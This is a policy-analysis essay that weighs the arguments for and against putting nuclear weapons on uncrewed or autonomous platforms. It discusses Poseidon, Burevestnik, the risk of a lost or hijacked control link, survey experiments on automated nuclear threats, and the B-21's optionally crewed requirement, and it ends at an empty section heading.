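# Should uncrewed or autonomous platforms ever carry nuclear weapons?

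## Which uncrewed nuclear weapons are in dispute

Nuclear weapons usually travel the last part of the way to their targets with nobody aboard. Intercontinental ballistic missiles and cruise missiles guide themselves after launch, and bombs fall from aircraft. People launch or release them from submarines, cockpits and underground launch centres. Drone technology could remove the crew from some aircraft and submarines, so that an uncrewed vehicle might carry a nuclear weapon for hours or days before anyone had decided to use it. Some analysts want governments to rule this out in advance. Analysts disagree about whether this category includes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, uncrewed underwater weapon that Russia is developing.

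Read literally, a rule against uncrewed nuclear weapons would cover every nuclear missile, since missiles carry no crew. That would be disarmament, which has its own arguments and literature. A narrower rule would have to define what separates a drone bomber from a missile.

### When sending the weapon out is the decision to strike

Most of the debate starts from a distinction between nuclear launch platforms and nuclear delivery vehicles, drawn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces. A launch platform is what launches the weapon, such as a submarine, an aircraft, a missile silo with its control centre, or a truck that carries and fires missiles. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that takes the warhead from launch to target, and it is not meant to return. Unlike delivery vehicles, platforms have historically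 had people in them or directly in charge of them.

Whether an uncrewed platform is recoverable matters because a recoverable drone can be sent out with a nuclear weapon before anyone has decided to carry out a nuclear strike, whereas launching a nuclear missile means that decision has already been made (Depp and Scharre, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*). The drone might be sent to warn an adversary or to be nearer the target in case an order comes later, and it might return with the weapon still attached.

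The test is whether sending the vehicle out is itself the decision to strike. If it is, the absence of a crew changes fairly little, because people have made the decision before the vehicle moves. Otherwise, a live weapon spends time away from base while the decision is still open. This is also true of a crewed bomber on airborne alert, but its crew has physical custody of the bomb. With nobody aboard, control depends on a communications link and onboard software, and the dangers of patrol come from that dependence. The dispute is therefore about uncrewed vehicles sent out while the decision to strike is still open, and "nuclear-armed drone" here means a recoverable platform of that kind.

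### Crew, autonomy and authority

People on all sides of this debate tend to confuse three separate questions. The first is crew, or whether anyone is aboard. The second is autonomy, or how much the machine can do for a period without human input, from holding a course to picking a target. The third is authority, or whether a person decides on nuclear use. The phrase "human in the loop" concerns authority and means that the system cannot act against a target until a person selects and authorises the action. With a human "on the loop", the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

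A government can promise human control of its nuclear weapons without promising to put crews aboard the aircraft that carry them. For example, an officer in a ground station could steer a remotely piloted bomber over a satellite link, receive the national leader's order, check it and release the weapon. The bomber would have no crew and little autonomy. A human would be in the loop throughout, so the government could truthfully say that humans control its nuclear weapons.

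A ballistic missile in flight is wholly automatic, but a person has already decided to launch it. By the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collect, Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, left the launch decision to people but automated the transfer of authority to them. Sensors would detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would wait for word from the General Staff. If none came, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.

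### Four weapons and one awkward result

The test is easy to apply to a ballistic missile. Once the missile leaves its silo or submarine, automation holds its trajectory and inertial or star-sighting instruments guide it to the target that people assigned, so the order to launch is also the order to strike. The same is true of an ordinary nuclear cruise missile. It takes longer to reach its target and manoeuvres on the way, but its limited fuel means it cannot wait long for instructions.

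Launching a drone bomber on patrol does not commit anyone to a strike, and any later decision to strike has to reach the aircraft in flight. Such bombers are still mostly hypothetical. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian Air Force lieutenant general who said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

One-way weapons that can loiter before striking are a difficult case. Horowitz and colleagues concede in a note that if a delivery vehicle can loiter before it receives authority to strike, its launch need not mean that an attack is imminent. They credit the point to Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state. In the speech *Stability Engagement With Nuclear "Third Parties"*, Ford (2019) imagined a cruise missile of essentially unlimited range that a government could put into an indefinite "holding pattern" to frighten an opponent into concessions.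 He thought this would probably lead to unpredictable escalation, because an attack would seem to the opponent to be already under way.

Such a missile is a delivery vehicle under the first definition and behaves like a patrolling drone under the test. The definition and the test usually give the same result, so writers switch between them, but the test is the better guide to the danger. A rule that covered only recoverable vehicles would not cover Ford's missile.

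Russia may be building such a weapon, Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that NATO calls Skyfall. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) reports a claim by Russia's chief of the general staff that it flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. That averages about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, and the distance is much longer than a direct flight from Russia to the United States. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) says the missile is generally claimed to be able to fly almost indefinitely. A prototype exploded in August 2019, killing five scientists.

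The United States had already worked on reactors for cruise missiles during the Cold War, under Project Pluto. Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) notes that one attraction of nuclear-powered weapons was that they could loiter near a target almost indefinitely until ordered to attack. It is unclear whether Russia wants Burevestnik for that. According to Liang and Karamitsu, Putin said in October 2025 that the armed forces still had to identify a way of employing it. If they fire it only on a strike order, it is a cruise missile with a very long range. If they launch it to loiter, the decision to attack is still open, as it is with a drone bomber, but the weapon cannot be brought back.

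### Poseidon: claims, figures and tests

Poseidon, earlier called Status-6 and known to NATO as Kanyon, raises the same difficulty under water, where communication is harder. It became public in 2015, when Russian television filmed a page of a briefing book during a meeting between Putin and defence officials. The chart on the page labelled it an "autonomous underwater vehicle", according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Putin announced it officially on 1 March 2018. According to Interfax's *Russia designs 'fantastic' unmanned subs*, he promised deep-diving vehicles that would travel between continents faster than any submarine or torpedo. He said they could carry conventional or nuclear weapons and destroy aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure.

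A submarine ejects Poseidon with a booster motor, and a small reactor is then supposed to take over. The Barents Observer reports in *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone* that Putin said this reactor is a hundred times smaller than a submarine's. Few other details are firm, since the published figures come from different sources and some have no clear source.

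| Feature | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20 metres; 24 metres in another account | Russian media, via TWZ; the longer figure is in The Barents Observer |
| Diameter and weight | About 1.8 metres; 110 tons | Russian media, via TWZ |
| Range | About 10,000 kilometres | Outside analysts, via TWZ |
| Speed | 70 knots; some say 100 | Horowitz and colleagues use 70, citing the naval analyst H. I. Sutton; TWZ thinks 100 may well be an exaggeration |
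| Depth | 1,000 metres | Reported without a named origin by The Barents Observer |
| Warhead | Two megatons | Arms control experts' suggestion, via TWZ; Putin spoke only of "massive nuclear ordnance" |

Russian television has long repeated the claim that Poseidon could raise a radioactive tsunami big enough to submerge a country. The Insider rejects it in *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026), citing calculations and modelling which show that an underwater nuclear explosion cannot produce such a wave.

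On 29 October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched Poseidon the day before and that, for the first time, the reactor had started and powered it for a while. TWZ found no independent verification. An observer had noticed six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya that day, but this is weak evidence of a test. The Barents Observer reported that Norway's intelligence service, which had confirmed the Burevestnik test a week earlier, would not comment on the Poseidon claim.

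The submarines are easier to verify. Russia already had the Belgorod, a converted cruise-missile boat, and on 1 November 2025 it launched the Khabarovsk. The defence ministry spoke vaguely of "robotic systems of various types", as quoted by Janes in *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025). TWZ reports in *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025) that the designers built the class around Poseidon from the outset and that the boat probably carries six. Russian military blogs report that the Khabarovsk first went to sea on 16 August 2026. Two days later, The Barents Observer, in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, had seen no official statement about the voyage.

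Three weeks before those trials, on Russia's Navy Day, Putin told sailors that Poseidon was in its final stage and that the aim was to complete the work and put it on combat duty, as Petrov (2026) reported in *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*. By his own account, it was not yet in service. The Insider says there is no confirmation that a finished, deployable weapon exists, and that nobody can test the complete system, including its warhead, without risking an environmental catastrophe. The carrier exists and has left port, but the evidence for a working Poseidon still rests heavily on Putin's word. He has reasons to advertise it. Ina Holst-Pedersen Kvam of the Norwegian Naval Academy told The Barents Observer in 2023 that it was "primarily a psychological weapon".

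### Torpedo or patrol vehicle

Two works co-written by Paul Scharre classify Russia's Poseidon differently. Horowitz and colleagues group it with delivery vehicles, as a torpedo with more automation than usual. Depp and Scharre discuss it in a passage about nuclear weapons on drones, call it an uncrewed platform, and write that Russia could in principle send it on patrol. They offer no evidence that Russia plans to do so, but argue that its intentions are unclear and could change.

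The argument for calling Poseidon a torpedo is that it looks like one and does a torpedo's job. A submarine fires it, it carries a warhead to a target, and no public account describes it returning with the warhead unused. The Khabarovsk is also some evidence for this view, because Russia would have less need of large, expensive crewed submarines to carry Poseidon and do the patrolling if it meant the weapon to roam the oceans by itself.

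The argument for calling Poseidon a "patrol vehicle" rests on its reactor. TWZ places it somewhere between a torpedo and an uncrewed underwater vessel, and expects nuclear propulsion to let it cruise for extremely long periods before an attack. On Navy Day, Putin similarly called it "in essence" a crewless underwater vehicle. But endurance alone doesn't settle the question, because a weapon could spend three weeks on a winding route to a port chosen before launch, and the launch would still have been the decision to strike. Poseidon would count as a nuclear-armed drone only if it could return home, and as a loitering weapon of Ford's kind only if it could receive an order after launch.

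Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether it can do either. Radio travels badly through seawater, so a deep-running vehicle is hard to reach, and Horowitz and colleagues treat recall as an open question. Lenta.ru's *Атомная подлодка «Хабаровск»* (2026) used the phrase "impossible to cancel the strike" in its label for the story on the sea trials, but that is only a journalist's wording unless somebody with access to the design confirms it. Recall would also carry risks, because the system can fail and an intruder might be able to send instructions over the same channel.

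The record on target selection is a little clearer. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target. A Russian press article had suggested that it might use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces, which is a different ability. Sutton doubted even that, expecting Poseidon to follow simple, fairly direct routes because simple routes are reliable. The accounts of the 2025 test and the 2026 trials in TWZ, The Barents Observer and The Insider add nothing on recall or targeting.

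On this evidence, Poseidon as Russia has shown it is more likely a one-way torpedo than a waiting weapon. This is uncertain, because the difference could lie in software and operating orders, which satellites cannot photograph. That makes Poseidon an obvious obstacle to any ban.

### Two days in the water

Even if Poseidon is best understood as a torpedo, with the decision made at launch, its slowness raises a problem that ballistic missiles do not. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would need about 41 hours to cover the 2,900 nautical miles from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to the approaches of New York. From Bear Island in the Barents Sea, 4,000 nautical miles away, it would need about 57 hours. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour. The dispute over Poseidon's speed hardly matters here, since even at 100 knots the two journeys would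 take 29 and 40 hours.

A war can change a good deal in that time. If Moscow launched from the Barents Sea and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire 20 hours later, the weapon would still be some 2,600 nautical miles from New York, with 37 hours to run. If Russia could not recall it, Russian negotiators would be unable to honour the ceasefire. They could keep quiet, or tell the Americans where to hunt for the weapon and hope they stopped it. Launching from near Bermuda, 750 nautical miles out, would shorten the run to just under 11 hours, which is still a long time in a nuclear war, and would bring the carrier submarine close to American coastal defences. A human would have decided on the strike, as the test requires, but in the Barents Sea case that decision would be based on facts two days old when the weapon arrived.

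How much harm the delay does depends on when Russia would fire. The Barents Observer describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the two sides have exchanged warheads. By then there may be no negotiations for the delay to disrupt. The delay does more harm if a government launches early in a crisis because it fears losing its submarines.

There is also an argument that Poseidon makes such a launch less likely. CSIS explains in *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* that Russia says it built its exotic weapons in response to American missile defence, and that the planned Golden Dome system has increased this worry. A torpedo travels underwater, where missile defences cannot intercept it. If Poseidon convinces Russian leaders that they could always retaliate, they have less reason to fear a disarming attack or to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues accept this reasoning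 but think the effect is small. Poseidon can hit ports, coastal cities and ships, but not inland command centres, missile fields or leadership bunkers, so Russia would still need its missiles to get through American defences to threaten those. They note that the gain in confidence could be larger for a state whose adversary keeps most of what it values on the coast.

Horowitz and colleagues are less sure about use at sea. A multi-megaton warhead makes little sense for a limited strike on land, because it would invite the escalation that a limited strike is meant to avoid. Russian leaders might find it easier to contemplate using one against a carrier group far from any city. Western governments that believed this might hold back in a crisis, or they might promise a nuclear reply to a nuclear attack on their ships. Horowitz and colleagues do not claim to know which.

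## The arguments for and against nuclear-armed drones

In *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, June 2009), Adam Lowther, a research professor at the US Air Force Research Institute, proposed replacing America's nuclear bombers with drones. He wrote that the bomber fleet was old and that only the 20 B-2s could get through modern air defences. He wanted a stealthy drone, developed from the Navy-funded X-47B demonstrator, to carry two B61 thermonuclear bombs.

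### What the 2009 drone would have bought

Lowther put the price at $150 million per drone, against more than $1 billion for each new crewed bomber. The bomber figure is roughly half the cost per aircraft of the B-2 programme, which spent $44 billion on 21 aircraft, so it includes development. He does not show how he reached the drone figure, and he treats the $1.4 billion already committed to earlier drone programmes as a head start, so the two figures may not count the same things. A B-2 can carry sixteen B61s, and a $1 billion bomber with the same capacity would cost about $63 million per bomb, compared with $75 million for a drone carrying two. The saving is per aircraft, since the Air Force could have had six drones at six airfields for the price of one bomber.

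Lowther wanted to disperse the drones. Each would be less than half the size of a B-52 and need a much shorter runway, so commanders could move them forward to more places in a crisis to show resolve. They could recall a drone before it released its bombs, which they cannot do with a ballistic missile. A drone could also change course to follow a moving target, loiter if the target disappeared, and fly through radiation that might kill a pilot.

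Most of these advantages have little to do with removing the crew. A crewed bomber can also turn back, loiter and chase a mobile launcher, and a drone can use a short runway mainly because its airframe is small. The ability to fly through radiation is the only clear advantage of having no crew, and it would seldom matter until somebody had already used nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told reporters he had seen no good argument that an uncrewed global-strike aircraft would offer a significant advantage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

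### Endurance and the fear of a first strike

Later writers argue, more convincingly, that a drone does not get tired. Horowitz and colleagues point out that B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. With refuelling in the air, a drone could stay up until its engine lubricants ran low or something broke. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers bombers that stay aloft for weeks or months and submarines that stay at sea for years.

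The 80-hour flight was by Orion, a slow propeller-driven drone very different from a stealth bomber. The record for a refuelled aircraft, 64 days, belongs to a Cessna 172 that flew in 1958 with two men aboard. Nobody would ask a bomber crew to endure that, so the premise is probably right in practice, but fatigue is only one of several limits on a long patrol.

Endurance matters most to a state that doubts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose such a state has ten nuclear aircraft at two airfields and can keep three armed drones in the air at all times. If an enemy destroys both airfields, those three survive, and the enemy has to expect retaliation. Knowing this, the state's leaders have less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning. Horowitz accepts that drones might add to stability in this way for countries with few nuclear platforms.

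Scharre made a related point to Discover for its article *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*. He said that many nuclear-armed countries cannot build long-range bombers that would survive enemy air defences, and that this vulnerability might lead states such as North Korea, Pakistan and India to judge drones differently from the United States. Horowitz and colleagues add that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them without relying on the officer corps.

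Cheap drones are easier to shoot down than expensive ones, and drones that depend on refuelling need tankers and airfields that an enemy can also bomb. A more basic objection is that drones that survive an attack deter nobody unless someone can order them to strike. An enemy attempting a disarming attack would probably target command centres and radio stations as well as runways, so the states with the most to gain from nuclear-armed drones are also likely to lose contact with them in the war they bought them for. Missile submarines face this problem too, but they have people aboard. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which an officer would open if the government had been destroyed. A drone would need equivalent instructions in its software.

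Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that long patrols could help governments send signals, because a drone could stay near a potential target for longer than a crewed bomber. But the other side might misread the signal, because it might not be able to tell whether the nuclear-armed aircraft was waiting or starting its attack run. It might also be more willing to shoot the aircraft down, since no crew would die.

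### Control without custody

In *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), Alexander Velez-Green, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued that militaries should automate many things but not nuclear bombers. Shortly before, unnamed officials had told Pravda that a planned Russian hypersonic bomber would have an uncrewed variant, though nobody had confirmed the report. Velez-Green developed the argument with Horowitz and Scharre in 2019, and Depp and Scharre took it up again in 2024. The argument is that a drone on patrol depends on a communications link and software, which sometimes fail and which adversaries can attack. Losing control of the drone could mean losing the weapon or, in a crisis, setting off an escalation that neither side wanted.

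Horowitz and colleagues go further, saying that policymakers who send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol have effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to its communication links and automation. That seems too strong in general. If the drone cannot release a weapon without a fresh, authenticated order, people still make the decision, although they depend on machinery to carry it out. The claim fits better if the drone has instructions for what to do when no order comes.

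Depp and Scharre cite two cases to show that operators can lose control of drones. In 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170, a highly sensitive stealth drone, over Afghanistan, and Iran obtained it. In 2017, a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communication with it.

The Army drone is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, since any air force would hold a nuclear bomber to higher standards than a small tactical aircraft. The RQ-170 is stronger evidence, because the United States had good reason to keep it out of Iranian hands and still failed. Two incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and neither aircraft had the safeguards that a nuclear mission would require. But they show that losing a drone is a realistic possibility, which is enough to support the argument against nuclear-armed drones when the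 cargo is a thermonuclear bomb.

Software has also failed in aircraft with pilots. According to Horowitz and colleagues, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii. A drone could do the same only if its designers had foreseen the problem and its faulty software still worked well enough.

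### A lost link during a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and one has a drone carrying two nuclear bombs, circling over the sea 1,000 kilometres from the other's coast. Nobody has ordered a strike when the drone loses contact with its ground station. The officers there cannot tell whether a satellite has failed, the adversary is jamming the signal or an intruder has taken over the aircraft. The drone's software has even less information and may be unable to distinguish a broken antenna from the destruction of its own country's capital. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses contact.

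The obvious default for a drone that loses contact with its operators is to return home, which Horowitz and colleagues mention as a possible fail-safe. This works if the drone can still navigate, has enough fuel and has a runway to land on. If the adversary is also jamming satellite navigation, the drone may drift into the wrong airspace. If the airfield is under attack, the drone brings its bombs back to where they are most likely to be destroyed. If the drones reliably return when jammed, the adversary could also use jamming to send the whole airborne force home.

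The drone could keep circling while engineers try to restore the link. This avoids a hasty move, but only until the fuel runs low, and a tanker may be unable to refuel an aircraft that does not respond to commands. The adversary, meanwhile, sees a nuclear-armed aircraft loitering off its coast. The drone's owner can call to say that no attack is under way, but it has to admit that it no longer controls the aircraft, and the adversary may not believe either statement.

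Ditching in deep water ends the patrol and keeps the aircraft away from cities. It also leaves two nuclear bombs on the seabed, where the owner has to find them before somebody else does. If a lost link always leads to ditching, an adversary with a good enough jammer can force the owner's drones into the sea with their bombs.

The last option is for the drone to follow earlier orders. It might have instructions to attack a chosen target if it receives no signal for six hours, on the assumption that silence means the government has been destroyed. This would preserve the ability to retaliate after a successful first strike. But a six-hour communications fault would also trigger a nuclear attack, even if the two governments had already settled the crisis.

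Bomber crews can lose radio contact too. During the Cold War, American crews on alert turned back unless they received a valid order to continue, and engineers could program a drone to do the same. This is a good reply to the fear of an accidental strike, because a drone that always tried to return and never attacked without an order would be much more likely to lose its bombs than to use them. The reply is weaker for a state that wants drones because it fears an attack that would kill its leaders. Drones that returned home when the orders stopped would defeat that purpose, so such a state has a reason to program them to follow their earlier orders instead.

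### Attacking the link

As with Poseidon, a channel that carries a recall order might also carry a forged one. Horowitz and colleagues note that an operator could cut the link and make the drone fully autonomous, but this would give up recall and close only some routes for an intruder. An attacker could still tamper with the aircraft on the ground or plant malicious code through its maintenance software, and nobody would be aboard to notice the trouble and physically disconnect a critical system. In the worst case they describe, which they consider less likely, a third party takes over one state's drone and uses it to attack another, so that the two go to war.

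As a compromise between an open link and no link, engineers could design the drone to receive signals without transmitting and to accept only a few encrypted commands, such as an order to return. That would make it much harder to hijack. But its operators would not know where it was or whether it had received their commands, and an adversary could still cut the link by jamming the signal, which does not require breaking the encryption.

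War games cited in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) give little reason to assume that the risk would deter leaders from attacking a nuclear power's control systems in a crisis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the games with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command systems used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack. War games are only a rough guide to how real leaders would act.

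American nuclear bombs carry permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone without the right code from arming them. A hacker who steered a drone to a foreign airfield would have its bombs but could not simply set them off, which considerably weakens the most alarming version of the hacking argument. The captor would still gain nuclear material and design secrets, and the two governments would face a crisis. The unlocking code also has to reach the weapon on a drone. If it is sent over the drone's communications link, a broken link prevents retaliation, and if it is stored on board, the lock offers less protection.

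In 2009, Lowther had a different answer to the worry about a captured bomb. He thought a safer new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, could partly address it. The United States never built that warhead.

### What crews have done with nuclear weapons

The case for human custody of nuclear weapons assumes that people look after them well, and the record is mixed. In January 1966 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. Three of the bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The fourth fell into the sea, and the Navy took nearly three months to recover it. Two years later another B-52 with four bombs aboard crashed near Thule in Greenland after cushions near a heater in the crew compartment caught fire, so the crew's presence was part of the cause.

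Crews have also carried nuclear weapons without knowing it, and physical custody does little good if the custodians do not know what they have. In August 2007, a crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. A year earlier, according to Armed Forces Journal, the US military had shipped secret nuclear fuses to Taiwan as helicopter batteries.

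These cases rule out the claim that crewed bombers are safe and drones are not, but they do not support the endurance argument. Both B-52s were flying airborne alert missions, in which the United States kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. The Air Force ended these flights in 1968 after the Thule crash, and long-endurance drones would give governments a way to resume them. Keeping four aircraft in the air all year takes about 35,000 flying hours. Lengthening each sortie from 40 hours to 80 would halve the number of take-offs, from 876 to 438, but the bombs would spend just as long in the air. Drones that refuel in flight would also have to repeat the manoeuvre that went wrong over Palomares. A crash today would probably spread less contamination, because modern B61 bombs use explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, but it would still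 leave a nuclear weapon on someone's territory.

People can also make bad decisions while formally in control. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Horowitz and colleagues recount that Army investigators found the operators had trusted their automated radars too readily. The opposing example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 reported an apparent American missile launch as a malfunction, though he later put the odds that it was real at 50/50. Petrov sat at a warning console, so his case does not show that bombers need pilots. But it helps explain why almost everyone except a ruler who fears a coup would see a crew's ability to hesitate or disobey as a safeguard rather than a defect.

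### Would automation make threats more believable?

Another possible argument for autonomous nuclear drones is that they would deter better because a machine would carry out a threat that a leader might abandon. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the general idea in survey experiments, with final results reported in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They asked people in Britain to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically.

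In the first study, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised respondents' estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and of an accidental launch by over 13 points. Under the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary threat. A second study, with about 1,060 people, left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

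The third study presented both versions to 117 members of Parliament. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, even though they thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat (38.5% and 39.1%). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters.

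All three studies concern automated launch, and none tests whether placing a weapon on a drone makes a threat more credible. A drone that waits for a human order leaves its owner free not to strike, so the results are relevant only to drones with standing orders to strike. Even for those drones, the results have a limitation, because respondents in the experiments were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this because, as Horowitz and colleagues observe, automation is in the software and is hard to demonstrate before a crisis.

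### What better software would change

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning "not sufficiently mature" to operate without human control in nuclear operations. That was reasonable for the systems of the time, but it is now out of date, and the case against nuclear-armed drones should not rest on it. Better software could help a damaged aircraft fly home, navigate without satellites or recognise jamming, which would weaken the premise that onboard automation cannot cope with surprises.

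Custody and communications will remain problems however good the software becomes. After a forced landing, there would still be no one with the bombs to guard them. If an order never arrived, the software could not recover it. A very capable system might infer from other evidence that the capital had been destroyed, but it could not find out whether the president had changed his mind an hour earlier. The reliability of the automation, however, is still an open question, and the answer is changing.

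Improvements in artificial intelligence could even add to the danger. Horowitz worries that confidence in the technology might persuade leaders to deploy nuclear-armed drones, and that people trust new technology most readily during periods of hype, before they have learned its limits. He still expects most countries to avoid these drones if they think they would lose control of them, because militaries want command of their most destructive weapons. He admits that Russia is a large exception.

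Lowther later became more cautious. He and the political scientist Stephen Cimbala wrote *The Role of Drones in Nuclear Deterrence* for Global Security Review after the war in Ukraine had shown how useful drones could be. They still think that nuclear-armed drones could be stealthier and more flexible than ballistic missiles, and that mobile or concealed drones could help a state keep a second-strike capability. But they warn that greater autonomy could make accidental or unauthorised use more likely, and they recommend that nuclear-armed states negotiate limits on drones, "including restrictions on nuclear payloads".

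## What the United States has promised about the B-21 and human control

The B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the US Air Force, is the American aircraft most likely to become a nuclear-armed drone. The Air Force asked for an aircraft that could fly with or without a crew, though the bombers it expects to field from 2027 will have two pilots. The United States has promised that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but not that every aircraft carrying them will have a crew aboard.

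### Is the B-21 optionally crewed?

The United States requires the B-21 to be optionally crewed, but in practice the aircraft has so far been crewed. The U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet describes it as nuclear capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". The requirement is older than the contract. In 2017, *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable*, from The War Zone (now TWZ), published extracts from a Defense Department Inspector General audit completed on 8 September 2015. Officials had blacked out most of the audit, but the legible parts include a directive from the Secretary of Defense ordering a bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations". BloombergQuint's *Secret $97 Billion Bomber Praised by Pentagon's Watchdog* (2017) describes the same requirement as an option to fly missions without a crew.

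The public versions of the requirement set no date. In *Air Force Bomber Contract Awarded*, a 2015 briefing for Congress, Gertler expected the first bombers to have crews, with uncrewed flight possible several years after initial operational capability. "Right now it's manned, with the option to do unmanned in the future," Randall Walden, who ran the office developing the bomber, said at a conference in September 2016, according to Carr in *B-21*, the Air Force's account of the session. Walden said the remaining question was when to add the capability.

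It is still unclear whether anyone has built an uncrewed mode for the B-21. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*, published in November 2025, says a source with direct knowledge of the programme told reporters in 2022 that developers were keeping the option open. The article still calls fully uncrewed operations "very aspirational". There is no public evidence that the Air Force has flown a B-21 without a crew or funded the work needed to finish an uncrewed mode, but much of the programme is secret, so the work may have been done.

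TWZ gives practical reasons for wanting an uncrewed mode. Nobody would have to rescue a crew shot down deep inside enemy territory, and the Air Force could move bombers between bases without tying up pilots. Neither reason depends on carrying nuclear weapons. But the Air Force would be sending an expensive aircraft full of secret technology into danger with nobody aboard. The fact sheet puts the average procurement cost at $692 million in 2022 dollars.

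Removing the crew would not save much money either. Flying's *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone* reports that the Air Force dropped plans for an uncrewed companion about the size of the B-21 because it was not cost-effective. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that taking the crew out of a large aircraft does not make it much cheaper. This weakens part of the financial case for drone bombers, although Lowther's 2009 proposal was for a much smaller aircraft.

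The B-21's nuclear role has a firmer timetable than uncrewed flight. According to the audit, Congress required the bomber to be able to carry nuclear weapons at initial operational capability and to be certified to use them two years later. If uncrewed flight comes several years after initial capability, as Gertler expected, the Air Force will probably have a certified nuclear bomber before it has an uncrewed one. It would then have to decide whether to let the B-21 fly nuclear missions without a crew.

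The audit also lists what the aircraft must be able to do with the B61-12 nuclear bomb, including "initializing, authorizing, and pre-arming" it. Without a crew, an officer on the ground would have to command those steps over a communications link, or software would have to carry them out. The published extracts contain no rule against either, though the blacked-out pages might contain one.

### What Air Force officers have said about nuclear missions

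General Kowalski's doubts, voiced while the Air Force was still planning the bomber, were practical, and better technology might have changed his mind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he was "not particularly vested either way" on whether the aircraft should have a crew. He asked whether modelling, simulation and artificial intelligence were good enough to guarantee an aircraft "that consistently comes back to a US base" and provides "that surety we need". "Surety" is the military's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control, but Kowalski was talking about global strike in general and did not mention nuclear weapons by name.

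In February 2014, the U.S. Air Force addressed nuclear missions in *RPA Vector*, its plan for drones up to 2038. The plan allowed for uncrewed long-range strike aircraft, mentioning "potential unmanned versions" in its passage on precision attack, but was more cautious about nuclear strike, which it said "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed". Even with safeguards, the plan said, the Air Force might not consider drones for the mission. It called for "ethical discussions and policy decisions" in the near term, so that the technology would not develop without guidance. More than twelve years later, there is no public decision on whether drones may carry out nuclear strikes.

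The most often quoted statement came from General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, at the same September 2016 session as Walden's. "We're planning on being manned," Rand said. His own preference, he added, was clear: "I like the man in the loop". By this he meant a pilot of either sex, and he felt it most strongly about the "dual-capable" mission, which covers the bomber's nuclear and conventional roles.

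Depp and Scharre write that Rand noted the B-21 would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons. His recorded words are weaker, since "planning" describes an intention and "I like" a preference, and neither commits his successors. Depp and Scharre add that Rand's view is not official policy, though other senior officers may share it. The Air Force, the Pentagon and the White House have made no firmer public pledge.

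Rand also used "in the loop" to mean in the cockpit, but in the Pentagon's formal sense the human could be thousands of miles away. Anyone who takes the phrase in Rand's sense will misread later policy documents as guaranteeing a crew aboard.

### One pilot or two

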